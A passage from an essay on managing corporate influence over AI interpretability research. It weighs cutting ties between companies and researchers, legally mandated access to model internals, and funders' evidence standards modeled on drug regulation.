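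Some critics would rather cut the ties between companies and researchers than manage them. Abdalla and Abdalla favor this approach, known as sequestration, but acknowledge that researchers can hardly study companies' systems critically without access to them. They suggest laws that would force companies to give independent academics access. For interpretability research, that access would have to include the internals of commercial models. Until such laws exist, cutting all ties would leave the study of the most capable models to the labs' own staff.

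Another option is to set standards for evidence instead of changing who gets money. *Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit companies' influence because they limit the variety of research methods. For example, if regulators insist on evidence that patients live longer, a company gains little by funding researchers who only measure heartbeats. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences already set similar requirements in some of their interpretability calls. Such rules make flattering measures less useful, but they work better for judging finished methods than proposals for new ones.
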